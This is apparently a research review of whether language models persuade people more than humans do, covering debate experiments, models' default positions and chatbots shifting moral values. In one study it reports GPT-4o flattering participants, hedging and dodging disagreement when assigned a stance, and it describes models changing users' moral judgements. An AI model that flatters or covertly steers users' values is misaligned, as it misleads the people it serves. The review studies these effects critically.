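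In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, von Hippel advises people who need to convince others to start by convincing themselves. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has doubts, and expects overconfidence to backfire in the long run. A single short chat with a stranger would hardly reveal this, because the persuader never has to face the listener again after being proved wrong.

### Genuine dissent and devil's advocates

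Research on group decisions compares people who really disagree with people who only pretend to. Most of it does not measure whether sincerity persuades, though it is often cited as evidence that it does.

The compensation experiment that Spirituality & Health describes compared sincere dissenters with role-playing dissenters who used the same arguments, and it included a group that met no dissent. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. A dissenter could do well on this measure by making people think harder, even if no one adopted the dissenter's view.

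Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, note that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to shore up their initial view. If so, a speaker who attacks an opinion could even strengthen it when listeners know the speaker is playing a role. In their own experiment, the researchers varied whether the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned position, knew that the advocate opposed it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in any of these three conditions.

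The first case is the most revealing because the devil's advocate believed the position they argued but still had less effect on the group than the genuine dissenter. This suggests that openly assigning someone a role weakens their effect on a group, whatever they believe. In most chat experiments, nobody tells the persuadee about the assignment, so this particular loss should not occur.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that genuine disagreement reduced the tendency of groups of employees and managers to seek information confirming their preference, and did so more than a devil's advocate. They identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. But the groups differed in more than sincerity. Members of a divided group start out with different preferences and may have different reasons for them, while the devil's advocate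 had to supply the opposing preference and the reasons for it alone. Also, a group that searches for information more evenly may still choose what it first preferred.

Dissent can be useful without persuading the listener. Nemeth tells Behavioral Scientist that a single challenger frees people from the pressure of a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong. A one-to-one chat has no majority to break up, and the experimenter counts only movement towards the persuader's position. These studies therefore give a reason to think that listeners respond to sincerity, but they don't estimate how many points of attitude change it produces.

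### What listeners infer about the speaker

A persuader benefits from seeming sincere only if listeners can tell sincere speakers from insincere ones. Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967) that readers do this poorly. They gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba and asked what each writer really thought. Students who were told that the writer had no choice of side made some allowance for this, but still judged the writers of pro-Castro essays to be more favourable to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro essays.

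A persuadee who isn't told that the persuader was assigned a position has even less reason to doubt that the persuader believes it. Persuadees will usually take an insincere persuader for a sincere one and trust both equally, so sincere persuaders gain no advantage from that trust.

Sincerity can also count against a speaker. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken argued that listeners may distrust a speaker either because they think her background has given her a one-sided view of the facts or because they think she is changing what she says to suit her audience. In their experiment, speakers were more persuasive when they took a position that listeners had no reason to expect from their background or audience.

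People expect a nurse to argue for higher nursing pay. She may be sincere and know the subject, but listeners may attribute her opinion to self-interest. If an experimenter assigned her to argue against the pay rise and she mentioned her job, they might find her unusually credible, although she wouldn't believe her own argument. In an anonymous chat, people learn a speaker's job or interests only if the speaker mentions them. A nurse who sincerely supports the rise can truthfully describe her shifts on the ward, which may make her sound both better informed and more biased. Which effect is stronger will vary with the topic.

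### How large the advantage could be in an anonymous text chat

A rough calculation from the debate scores suggests that a convinced supporter of a position would shift persuadees' ratings about 1 point more on the 0–100 scale than a convinced opponent arguing the same position. This assumes that the two differ by two standard deviations of belief, and that the estimated 0.028 is the gain in performance, in standard deviations, for each of those, which gives a total of 0.056. It also assumes that changes in persuadees' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

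That figure is probably too low, because the factual question was a poor measure of conviction. If answers to it correlated at only 0.3 with real support for the position, and mattered only as a sign of that support, the effect of real support would be about three times as large, or nearly 4 points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 8 points. This calculation can only separate plausible effect sizes from implausible ones, because the correlation and the spread are assumptions and adjudicators' scores are an imperfect substitute for changes of opinion.

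We can't get a better number from the interview experiment. Suppose a supporter is 60 points more confident in a policy than an opponent. At the experiment's rate of 0.32 points per point of confidence, sincerity alone would add 19 points, more than the whole 13-point effect in the invented example of a successful conversation. The rate was so high because interviewers had almost nothing to judge by except the contestant's confidence. In a chat about policy, the persuadee has the arguments and her own opinions to judge by.

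Believing what one argues should be less of an advantage in text than in speech, because text hides the speaker's voice and face, and the persuadee does not know who was assigned which side. But people without debate training may do much worse when they have to argue against their convictions, which would increase the advantage. A bonus for persuading and a short briefing would help them.

An advantage of 1 to 4 points for believers therefore seems plausible, though the evidence doesn't rule out zero or an advantage near 8. When half the human persuaders believe what they argue, the average for all of them is, by the mixture formula, lower than the believers' average by half that advantage, which is half a point to 2 points in the plausible range and about 4 at most. Assigning people positions regardless of belief could alone account for a model's lead of 1 or 2 points over human persuaders,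 but would be a poor explanation for a lead of 8.

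## What counts as a language model's own position

People may gain 1 to 4 points by arguing for what they believe, but models may also argue better for some positions than for others. If they do, assigning positions at random lowers the average for models as well as for people. To test this, researchers need to identify something in a model that corresponds to holding a position.

The usual candidate for a language model's own position is its default position. Researchers could also let the model choose a side, or look at the values its developer or user has given it.

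The side a model chooses is a poor guide to its own position, because a model that is trying to win may pick whatever its audience already favours. Values from training are closer to a person's convictions, and they affect the model's default answers. The developer put them there, but they are already in place when an experiment begins, like the views a person got from his parents. Values in a prompt are different. Another prompt could give the same model the opposite values, so an experimenter who sets values this way is assigning a position.

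The relevant experiments had no human persuaders, so they can show whether a model persuades better when arguing for some positions than for others, but not whether it persuades better than a person.

### Whether a default is a belief

Researchers disagree about whether a consistent answer amounts to a belief. Carro and colleagues, who measured models' default positions before letting them debate, describe several views. Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as one of the main criteria for belief in a language model. By that standard, questions without a correct answer, such as most moral dilemmas, can't be part of a good test. Other researchers have asked models political and moral questions and interpreted stable answers as signs of underlying beliefs.

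Kabir, Esterling and Dong measure how deeply a model holds a belief by whether it keeps defending its answer against counterarguments. By that standard, a model that drops its default position to please a judge has only a shallow belief. Carro and colleagues reply that their models had instructions to persuade the judge, so switching sides may show only that the models followed those instructions, not that their beliefs changed.

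We can learn whether assigning a model a position handicaps it without settling whether the model believes its own answer. Researchers only need to record a stable answer before the conversation and compare how well the model argues for it and against it. The training data may have contained more and better arguments for the model's default answer, which would help it argue for that answer whether or not it believes it. Belief matters if we want to call the model sincere or accuse it of lying.

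A model's default position also depends on how the question is asked. A model that has to choose between two answers will pick one even if it would normally present both sides. In free discussion, models tend to shift towards the user's view.

### How models debated for and against their defaults

Carro and colleagues tested debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater who defends a false claim in good faith isn't lying, so the researchers wanted to know what positions the models held before the debate.

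The researchers started with 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were everyday moral dilemmas, and 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, told them to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and recorded each model's most common answer as its default. Then they reworded the questions and asked again. They discarded a question if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

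The models answered very consistently when they got the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same response and about 1.10 if it gives one answer, the other answer, and no clear stance equally often. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021.

For each question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's default answer. In one case a model ranked duty above retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend, and often switched to the judge's. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced an opponent, and the other two when they were alone with the judge. A model's choice of side changed with the audience and the format, while its answer to a plain question hardly varied.

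The models argued in two debate formats, with three turns each and about 200 words per turn. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. In simultaneous debates, both wrote at once and saw only the earlier rounds. Each model argued both sides of every question in the simultaneous debates, and the researchers also swapped the order in which the judge read the arguments. In other sessions, a model with no opponent tried to persuade the judge and answered the judge's questions.

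The judge was always Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the debaters. Its instructions told it to be objective and decide which answer was right on the strength of the arguments. It did not play the person described to the debaters.

Speaking second was a considerable advantage. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order had made no difference. The second speaker won far more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The simultaneous debates are therefore better evidence of persuasiveness.

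To rank the debaters, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o had −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The 199 points between first and last imply that o3 should beat Gemini about 76 per cent of the time, and it actually won 80 per cent.

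The researchers then rated each model as two debaters, one arguing for its default position and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their defaults, which matches the results without an opponent. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their defaults, but it did poorly when arguing against its own, which left it well behind overall.

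### Whether the position or the debater won

These results may reflect the questions more than the debaters. In one of the 145 questions, a personal trainer must decide whether to claim certifications he doesn't have, and in another, a judge in a criminal case must decide whether to take a bribe. All four models would presumably give the honest answer, and so would most listeners. A model defending its default answer would then also be defending the one that the debate's judge probably favours. The researchers kept only questions on which no model wavered, which may have made such one-sided cases more common.

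A judge that ignored the arguments and always voted for honesty would produce the same pattern of wins, and the judge in this experiment tended to give the same answer regardless of who was arguing. A better test would use only questions on which two models had opposite defaults, and have each model argue both sides. The answer that is easier to defend would then match only one model's default.

The debaters' prompts also asked them to convince the person described in them, who was likely to oppose the default, but the judge that decided the debate had instructions to be objective. A model arguing against its default may therefore have written for a sympathetic listener, perhaps by appealing to vengeance. Those arguments could have lost votes even if the model could defend either side equally well.

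One of the study's findings also fits poorly with its title. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its default, without telling GPT-5-chat which were which. It more often chose the arguments against the default as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also rated them somewhat more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking of the two in 46 per cent of comparisons.

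Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble lying in people, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, though they are unsure whether the comparison holds for models. A simpler possibility is that an obvious position, such as "He shouldn't lie about his qualifications", hardly needs an argument, while the opposite view needs a good one. If the better arguments lost more often, that would be consistent with a judge voting mostly on the position rather than the argument. But GPT-5-chat may also have leanings of its own, and nobody checked its ratings against human opinion.

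The experiment gives some reason to suspect that models argue better for their default positions. But no humans took part as debaters or judges, so we can't tell by how many points this would change a person's opinion.

### A voice assistant with and without a stance

*The AI's Poker Face* measured the opinions of 616 participants in the UK, who rated whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no stance. They never told it to persuade anyone, and it had to keep to an assigned stance only if the stance was tenable.

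The table converts the shifts to a 0–100 scale. They are relative to the control group, which did not talk to the model.

| Stance given to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion | Model introduced new evidence | Model engaged with the participant's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" | 98% of conversations | 85% of conversations |
| None | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
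| Too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

When GPT-4o was not given a stance, it still moved people towards "not far enough", and it was also more persuasive when told to argue for that side. The researchers conclude that the model leans towards this position and argues better for it.

Another possibility is that the model followed both instructions about equally well, and that any conversation with it about feminism moved people about 3 points towards "not far enough". The midpoint between the shifts produced by the two assigned stances is 2.9 points in that direction, close to the 3.7 points that the model produced without a stance. Each instruction moved opinion about 6.7 points from that midpoint. The shift of about 3 points could come from the model's default, but it could also occur because good arguments for "not far enough" are easier to find, or because people are reluctant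 to criticise feminism to someone they have just been talking to.

The transcripts suggest, though, that the model argued differently depending on which position it was given. When it had to say that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of only 25 per cent of the participants who disagreed, compared with 83 per cent when it argued the other side. It also hedged in 89 per cent of the "too far" conversations, compared with 56 to 66 per cent in the other two groups, and changed the subject to avoid an argument about twice as often. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the transcripts and agreed with a human coder about 92 per cent of the time on a test set of 19.

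Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated the model as about equally persuasive in all three groups. In most conversations, GPT-4o flattered participants or avoided real disagreement. This was associated with how persuasive people thought the model was, but not with how far their opinions moved. Asking listeners which persuader convinced them would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a model argues better for its default position.

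GPT-4o's evasiveness is almost the opposite of what GPT-5-chat found in the text debates, where models argued more aggressively and with better support when they opposed their default positions. The instructions may explain the difference. The debaters were told to win, point out flaws in the opponent's case and never concede, while GPT-4o had to maintain its stance only if it was tenable, so it could retreat. How much worse a model argues against its default position may depend on how firmly its instructions commit it to the opposing one, though some models concede even when told to argue for a falsehood.

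Taken at face value, the figures put GPT-4o's persuasive effect at 9.6 points on its default side and 6.7 points on average across both sides. Assigning it a side at random would therefore lower its average effect by 2.9 points, compared with an estimated 0.5 to 2 points for humans. But the 2.9 points come from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and they include any advantage that arguing "not far enough" gives every speaker. The experiment did not include human persuaders arguing both sides, who could have shown how large that advantage is.

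### When nobody asks the model to persuade

People usually ask a chatbot for information or advice rather than a debate. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques in such conversations. They turned 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. A language model played the user, in 15 styles ranging from factual questions to emotional venting.

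They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for 40 techniques in 7,657 replies, and all but three replies contained at least one. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69 per cent of replies, followed by framing, in 34 per cent. Encouragement appeared in 53 per cent of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 20 per cent overall. The user's style made much less difference than the topic.

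When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, logical appeals rose to 77 per cent of replies and framing rose by 18 percentage points. Prompts for the user to reflect fell by nearly 18 points, to under 4 per cent. Models therefore seem to use much the same techniques to advise as to persuade, but they encourage less reflection when persuasion is the goal.

The users were simulated, so this isn't evidence that the models changed anyone's mind. The list of techniques is also very broad. An explanation of why the sky is blue will probably contain an appeal to logic, but few people would call it persuasion. The count also doesn't show which position a technique supported, so it can't be used to identify a model's default position.

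The researchers also analysed 372 Reddit comments on the same posts. Only 63 per cent contained a persuasive technique, and 23 per cent appealed to logic. The commenters used negative emotions and personal testimony more than the models did. But these were written comments that readers had voted to the top, not taken from live conversations, and model replies tend to be long, which gives them more room for techniques. The comparison shows that the styles differed, but not which was more persuasive.

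Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a model that is supposed to stay neutral still affects people. Two hundred adults in the United States gave written advice on three dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions not to recommend anything, argue for any values or settle the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed summary of the considerations, which the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output.

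After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various priorities. The researchers subtracted the average rating for social values, such as tradition and caring for others, from the average for personal ones, such as independence and achievement. They then compared the change in this score since the first dilemma between participants who had talked with a model and those who had read the text.

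The effect was 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) towards personal values, depending on the model. Most of it came from values concerned with personal success. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model.

All three models moved people in the same direction, which could mean that the models share a leaning towards personal values. But the comparison group had no conversation, and talking a problem through with anyone may draw attention to what the person facing it wants. A human partner with the same instructions to stay neutral would have helped to separate these explanations and allowed a comparison between models and people. The result also doesn't show that participants gave different advice, since Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended.

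### Moral outlooks set by prompt

Developers and users can also deliberately give a model a moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, as deontologists do, and the other from the consequences for overall well-being, as utilitarians do. Both outlooks count as assigned values because the researchers chose them, whatever GPT-4o's default might have been.

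The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two versions and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more without the model. The researchers calculated separate scores for rule-based and consequence-based thinking, because someone can care about both.

Each version raised the score that matched its outlook and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and 0.98 in consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The lasting effect was substantial, with about 60 and 75 per cent of the gaps remaining, but the decline was larger than the "slight decay" Lyu and colleagues describe in their abstract.

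They interpret the lasting change as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. But the later test used the same dilemmas that people had discussed at length with the model, so some may have remembered their conclusions about each case without adopting a new outlook. The researchers also report that the change in outlook affected how people judged social and political policies in a second experiment, which would be harder to explain by memory alone. They didn't test human persuaders arguing from the same principles, so the size of the effect doesn't show that models are better than people at changing someone's outlook.

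In *Morally Programmed LLMs*, each participant's model kept one outlook throughout. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead made the chatbot's position depend on the participant's. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. The same chatbot could therefore condemn an action to one person and excuse it to another. For comparison, each participant also talked with a second chatbot that avoided moral topics.

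Among the 26 participants whose initial ratings were low enough that the chatbot argued for stricter views, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 about two weeks later. Among the 47 who returned for the follow-up, the average rating for actions the chatbot defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings in the comparison conversations barely changed. If these shifts are due to persuasion, a chatbot can change moral judgements without having a consistent position of its own. The differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks.

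The size of the effect is uncertain because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again. The comparison conversations covered both high and low ratings, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this shift towards the middle as an explanation. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a simpler safeguard, because they could then have compared people who gave the same first rating but heard opposite arguments.

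## Debates with assigned sides

In most debate experiments, people argue for a side they did not choose. Some researchers ask the debaters whether their own opinions changed, while others ask onlookers who argued better. These two measures can lead to very different conclusions about how a model compares with people.

### How the GPT-4 debates worked

Salvi and colleagues surveyed the debaters themselves. They recruited 900 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid each about $3 for a single debate. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on the first 820 participants, identifies the model as gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version. This is an early model by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to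 what current models can do.

Participants first answered questions about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website randomly assigned an opponent and a proposition to each person who had finished these questions. Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition and say how much they had thought about it before. They then learned which side they had to argue, which the website also chose at random. They had four minutes to write an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again.

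The 12 conditions combined the type of opponent (human or GPT-4), whether the opponent saw the participant's survey answers, and how strong people's opinions on the topic tended to be (weak, moderate or strong). Each condition had 50 debates, for a total of 600. When two people debated without personal data, the researchers measured the change in both people's opinions. When one person saw the other's survey answers, they measured only the change in the other person's opinion. This gave them 750 persuadees.

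The topics probably made it easier to argue an assigned side. The researchers started with 60 propositions and dropped the ten on which people agreed most and the 20 that people found hardest to debate. The remaining 30 included whether to keep the penny in circulation, whether to use animals in research and whether colleges should consider race in admissions. The researchers had already ruled out questions that need specialist knowledge, such as the future of the US Senate's filibuster, so that anyone could quickly think of reasons for both sides. On topics like these, knowing the subject well gives sincere persuaders less of an advantage.

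### What 81.2 and 64.4 per cent mean

The table shows how each kind of opponent, compared with a human who had no personal data, changed the odds that a participant would end at a higher level of agreement with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
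| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2 per cent figure is an increase in odds for people who gave the same first rating, and it applies only when GPT-4 had personal data. If 30 in 100 people ended at 4 or above after debating a human, that increase would raise the number to about 44. People often misquote the figure as meaning that GPT-4 changed 81 per cent of minds or was 81 per cent more persuasive than a human.

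Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a probability. They report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. The number follows from the odds:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

The 64.4 per cent figure compares two similar people, one of whom debated GPT-4 and the other a human. It is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 is ahead, leaving out ties, which are frequent on a five-step scale. It is not the share of debates GPT-4 won, since nobody judged who had won. If 40 per cent of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in about 39 per cent of all comparisons and the human in about 21 per cent. With equally good persuaders the figure would be 50 per cent, and the confidence interval for the odds corresponds to a range from 56 to 72 per cent.

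Both figures compare GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, but giving humans the data would not obviously have reduced the model's lead, because humans who had it were no more persuasive than those without it. They had to read the data and work out how to use it within the same few minutes, which GPT-4 could do almost at once.

The evidence that personal data helped GPT-4 is weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 with such data beat humans. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data directly gave a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in style between the two sets of GPT-4 messages. They suspect the model used the data to choose which issues to raise, but they did not test this.

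When GPT-4 had personal data, its lead was smaller on the topics where opinions were strongest, at 64.2 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant. The interval, from −14.7 to +216.1 per cent, was too wide to show that strong opinions made people harder to persuade. The division of topics by strength of opinion was also unreliable, since the researchers found in the working paper that it matched the strength of participants' own opinions very poorly.

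Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had debated a person. They may have found it less embarrassing to concede to a machine, or they may have taken a good argument as a sign that a machine had written it. When the researchers adjusted for what participants believed about their opponent, GPT-4 with personal data still raised the odds by 70.2 per cent.

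### What the assigned sides did to the result

Participants defended assigned sides, so the changes in their opinions include any effect of persuading themselves. In the working paper, people who debated a human with no personal data about them moved 0.22 of a step away from their opponent's position on the five-step scale, or 5.5 points on a 0–100 scale. People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.14 of a step towards its position, or 3.5 points.

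The model's lead is therefore 9 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 15 in the published analysis. About three-fifths of it comes from the human group moving away from their opponents' position. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own opening before they read their opponent's. They also mention that hearing an opposing view may have made people more committed to their original one. A group that wrote a case without facing an opponent would have helped separate these explanations.

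Self-persuasion may have been stronger in people who debated GPT-4 than in those who debated humans. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage, while humans wrote more, so people facing GPT-4 had less to read and perhaps more time to develop their own case. That would have made the model's lead look smaller than it was.

The other problem is that some human opponents had to argue against their own opinions. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that this could have weakened the human arguments, and they checked in two ways. First, they tested whether human opponents were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned side. They found no significant effect (p = 0.22), and in the working paper the estimated effect was negative.

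This test could easily have missed a modest benefit from sincerity. Opinion changes in debates between two humans had a standard deviation of 1.25 steps, or about 31 points on a 0–100 scale. If the 300 persuadees in those debates were split evenly between sincere and insincere opponents, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. Research on human persuaders suggests that a plausible advantage is 1 to 4 points, which is well within that margin.

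The second check kept only opponents whose assigned side matched their earlier opinion. If the human average had been low mainly because people were arguing against their beliefs, the model's lead should have shrunk. GPT-4 with personal data still raised the odds by 122.8 per cent compared with human opponents, but the confidence interval ran from 6.2 to 367.3 per cent, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger. Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign that people can argue credibly for a side they don't support, though they say the sample was too small to be sure.

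The size of the lead is a better reason to think the result would hold. If all the human opponents had been sincere, their average would probably be half a point to 2 points higher, and GPT-4 with personal data would still lead by at least 7 points. Even if the human average rose by 4 points, GPT-4 with personal data would lead by 5, although the uncertainty in the original estimate remains.

Without personal data, GPT-4's estimated lead was roughly 3 points, about a third of its lead with personal data, and might have been due to chance. Humans arguing for what they believed could plausibly have matched it or done slightly better, though GPT-4 might also have done better if it had argued only for its default positions.

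### When onlookers choose the winner

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a model against more skilled opponents. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Each debate had six turns. Five raters then read each debate without knowing who the speakers were, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

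Llama won 51.2 per cent of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 47 to 56 per cent. The real interval is wider because five verdicts on the same debate carry less information than five independent ones, so either side could easily have a small advantage.

The model ranked sixth among the 21 debaters on average score, although it won only half its debates. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, including how convincing it was. Its polish could therefore have raised its average score without winning it many more debates. The ranking is also imprecise because each human took part in only about five debates.

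A rater's verdict on who won a debate doesn't measure attitude change. A rater who opposes the motion can decide that the speaker in favour made the better case and still oppose it. A rater may also move partway towards one speaker's position but give the win to the opponent for making fewer mistakes.

Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own views before and after reading a debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they chose as the winner, whether a human or Llama had argued it. They may have chosen that side because it persuaded them, or they may have adjusted their opinion to match the verdict they were about to give. Llama won about half the verdicts, so if raters moved equally far towards human and model winners, it changed opinions about as much as its opponents did.

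The gap between winning a debate and changing the opponent's mind was clearer in an experiment where people argued for their own views. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), participants chose a topic, preferably one on which they had strong opinions. In 28 debates, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo worked out the participant's position and argued the opposite, following formal debating rules. Professional annotators judged that the model won or drew 56 per cent of these debates, but only 11 per cent of the participants said that they had changed their minds.

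The annotators also disagreed with the participants about which system was harder to beat. Participants thought they had won 50 per cent of their debates against ordinary ChatGPT and 40 per cent of those against the version with formal rules. The annotators put these figures at 30 and 44 per cent. There were only ten debates with ordinary ChatGPT, so the percentages are very rough, but they show how much a win rate can depend on who judges the debates.

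### Counting concessions

Robinson and colleagues scored 192 debates in two ways. Of these, 144 were between two models, 36 were between a human and a model, and 12 were between two humans. The human debaters were 13 computer science students, who argued from the left in some debates and from the right in others. They always debated how far government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and did not know whether their opponent was human.

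The researchers built a debating platform based on Henry Prakken's formal theory of dialogue. The platform keeps a list of each speaker's commitments, the statements that speaker has publicly accepted. A speaker who claims that hospitals need more public money becomes committed to that claim. If her opponent asks why and she replies that waiting lists are growing, she is committed to that too. She can also add her opponent's statement to her list by conceding it, or remove a statement from her list by retracting it.

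A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting her own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human takes part, the debate is a draw and each side gets half a win. Robinson and colleagues call the resulting score "logical persuasiveness", but it mainly measures which speakers hold on to their opening claim. Debaters can lose by honestly admitting defeat but not by ignoring a devastating objection.

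The score is also a poor measure of changed opinions when the sides are assigned. A left-wing student who has to argue from the right may concede because she agreed with her opponent all along. Some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which may have made it hard to argue either. The models, by contrast, had instructions that ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

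Models also judged whether they themselves had conceded, so a model that readily admitted defeat would score lower than one that rarely did. GPT-4o judged whether the human debaters had conceded, based on what they had written. The researchers acknowledge that a neutral judge might have produced different results.

For the second score, 3,234 people compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. The researchers ranked 22 debaters, comprising the 13 students and nine versions of three models (GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Some versions split the writing of a reply among several copies of the model, and some could also look up examples of political arguments.

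All nine versions of the models ranked above all 13 humans in the excerpt comparisons. On the score based on concessions, a human came first, and humans took five of the top ten places in the published ranking, although the researchers report six in their text. One version of GPT-4o dropped from first in the excerpt comparisons to thirteenth on concessions. The student whose excerpts ranked last came tenth on concessions.

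Robinson and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between rhetorical polish and sound argument, but some of it may reflect how readily each debater conceded. The ranking of individual humans is very uncertain because humans filled only 60 places in the debates, fewer than five per student. Mistral Medium never faced a human, and the researchers report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the rankings.

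The excerpt comparisons use much more data and suggest that readers found the models' writing more persuasive than the students'. They don't show that the models changed more minds, because nobody measured the readers' opinions. Individual readers disagreed a lot, although the overall ranking was similar among men and women and across most age and political groups.

### Pooling studies up to May 2025

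The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues combines the GPT-4 debates with other early comparisons of models and humans. It covers seven studies, selected from 112 papers, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 28 points, models lead by about half a point, and the interval runs from a 1.3-point lead for humans to a 2.6-point lead for models.

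The average is close to zero, but the relative persuasiveness of humans and models differed widely between studies. GPT-4 with personal data, for example, was more persuasive than human debaters by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76 per cent of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences and the rest was due to chance.

Seven of the 12 estimates compare single written messages rather than conversations, including all five estimates for the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The other five come from three studies of live exchanges. Two of these studies are the GPT-4 debate trial and the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, which appears in the meta-analysis under its earlier title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

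Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of language model, the format or the subject could explain the variation between studies. None of the three made a significant difference on its own, but a statistical model combining them accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. Relative to humans, language models did 0.49 standard deviations better in interactive exchanges than in single messages, and 0.22 standard deviations better on health than on politics.

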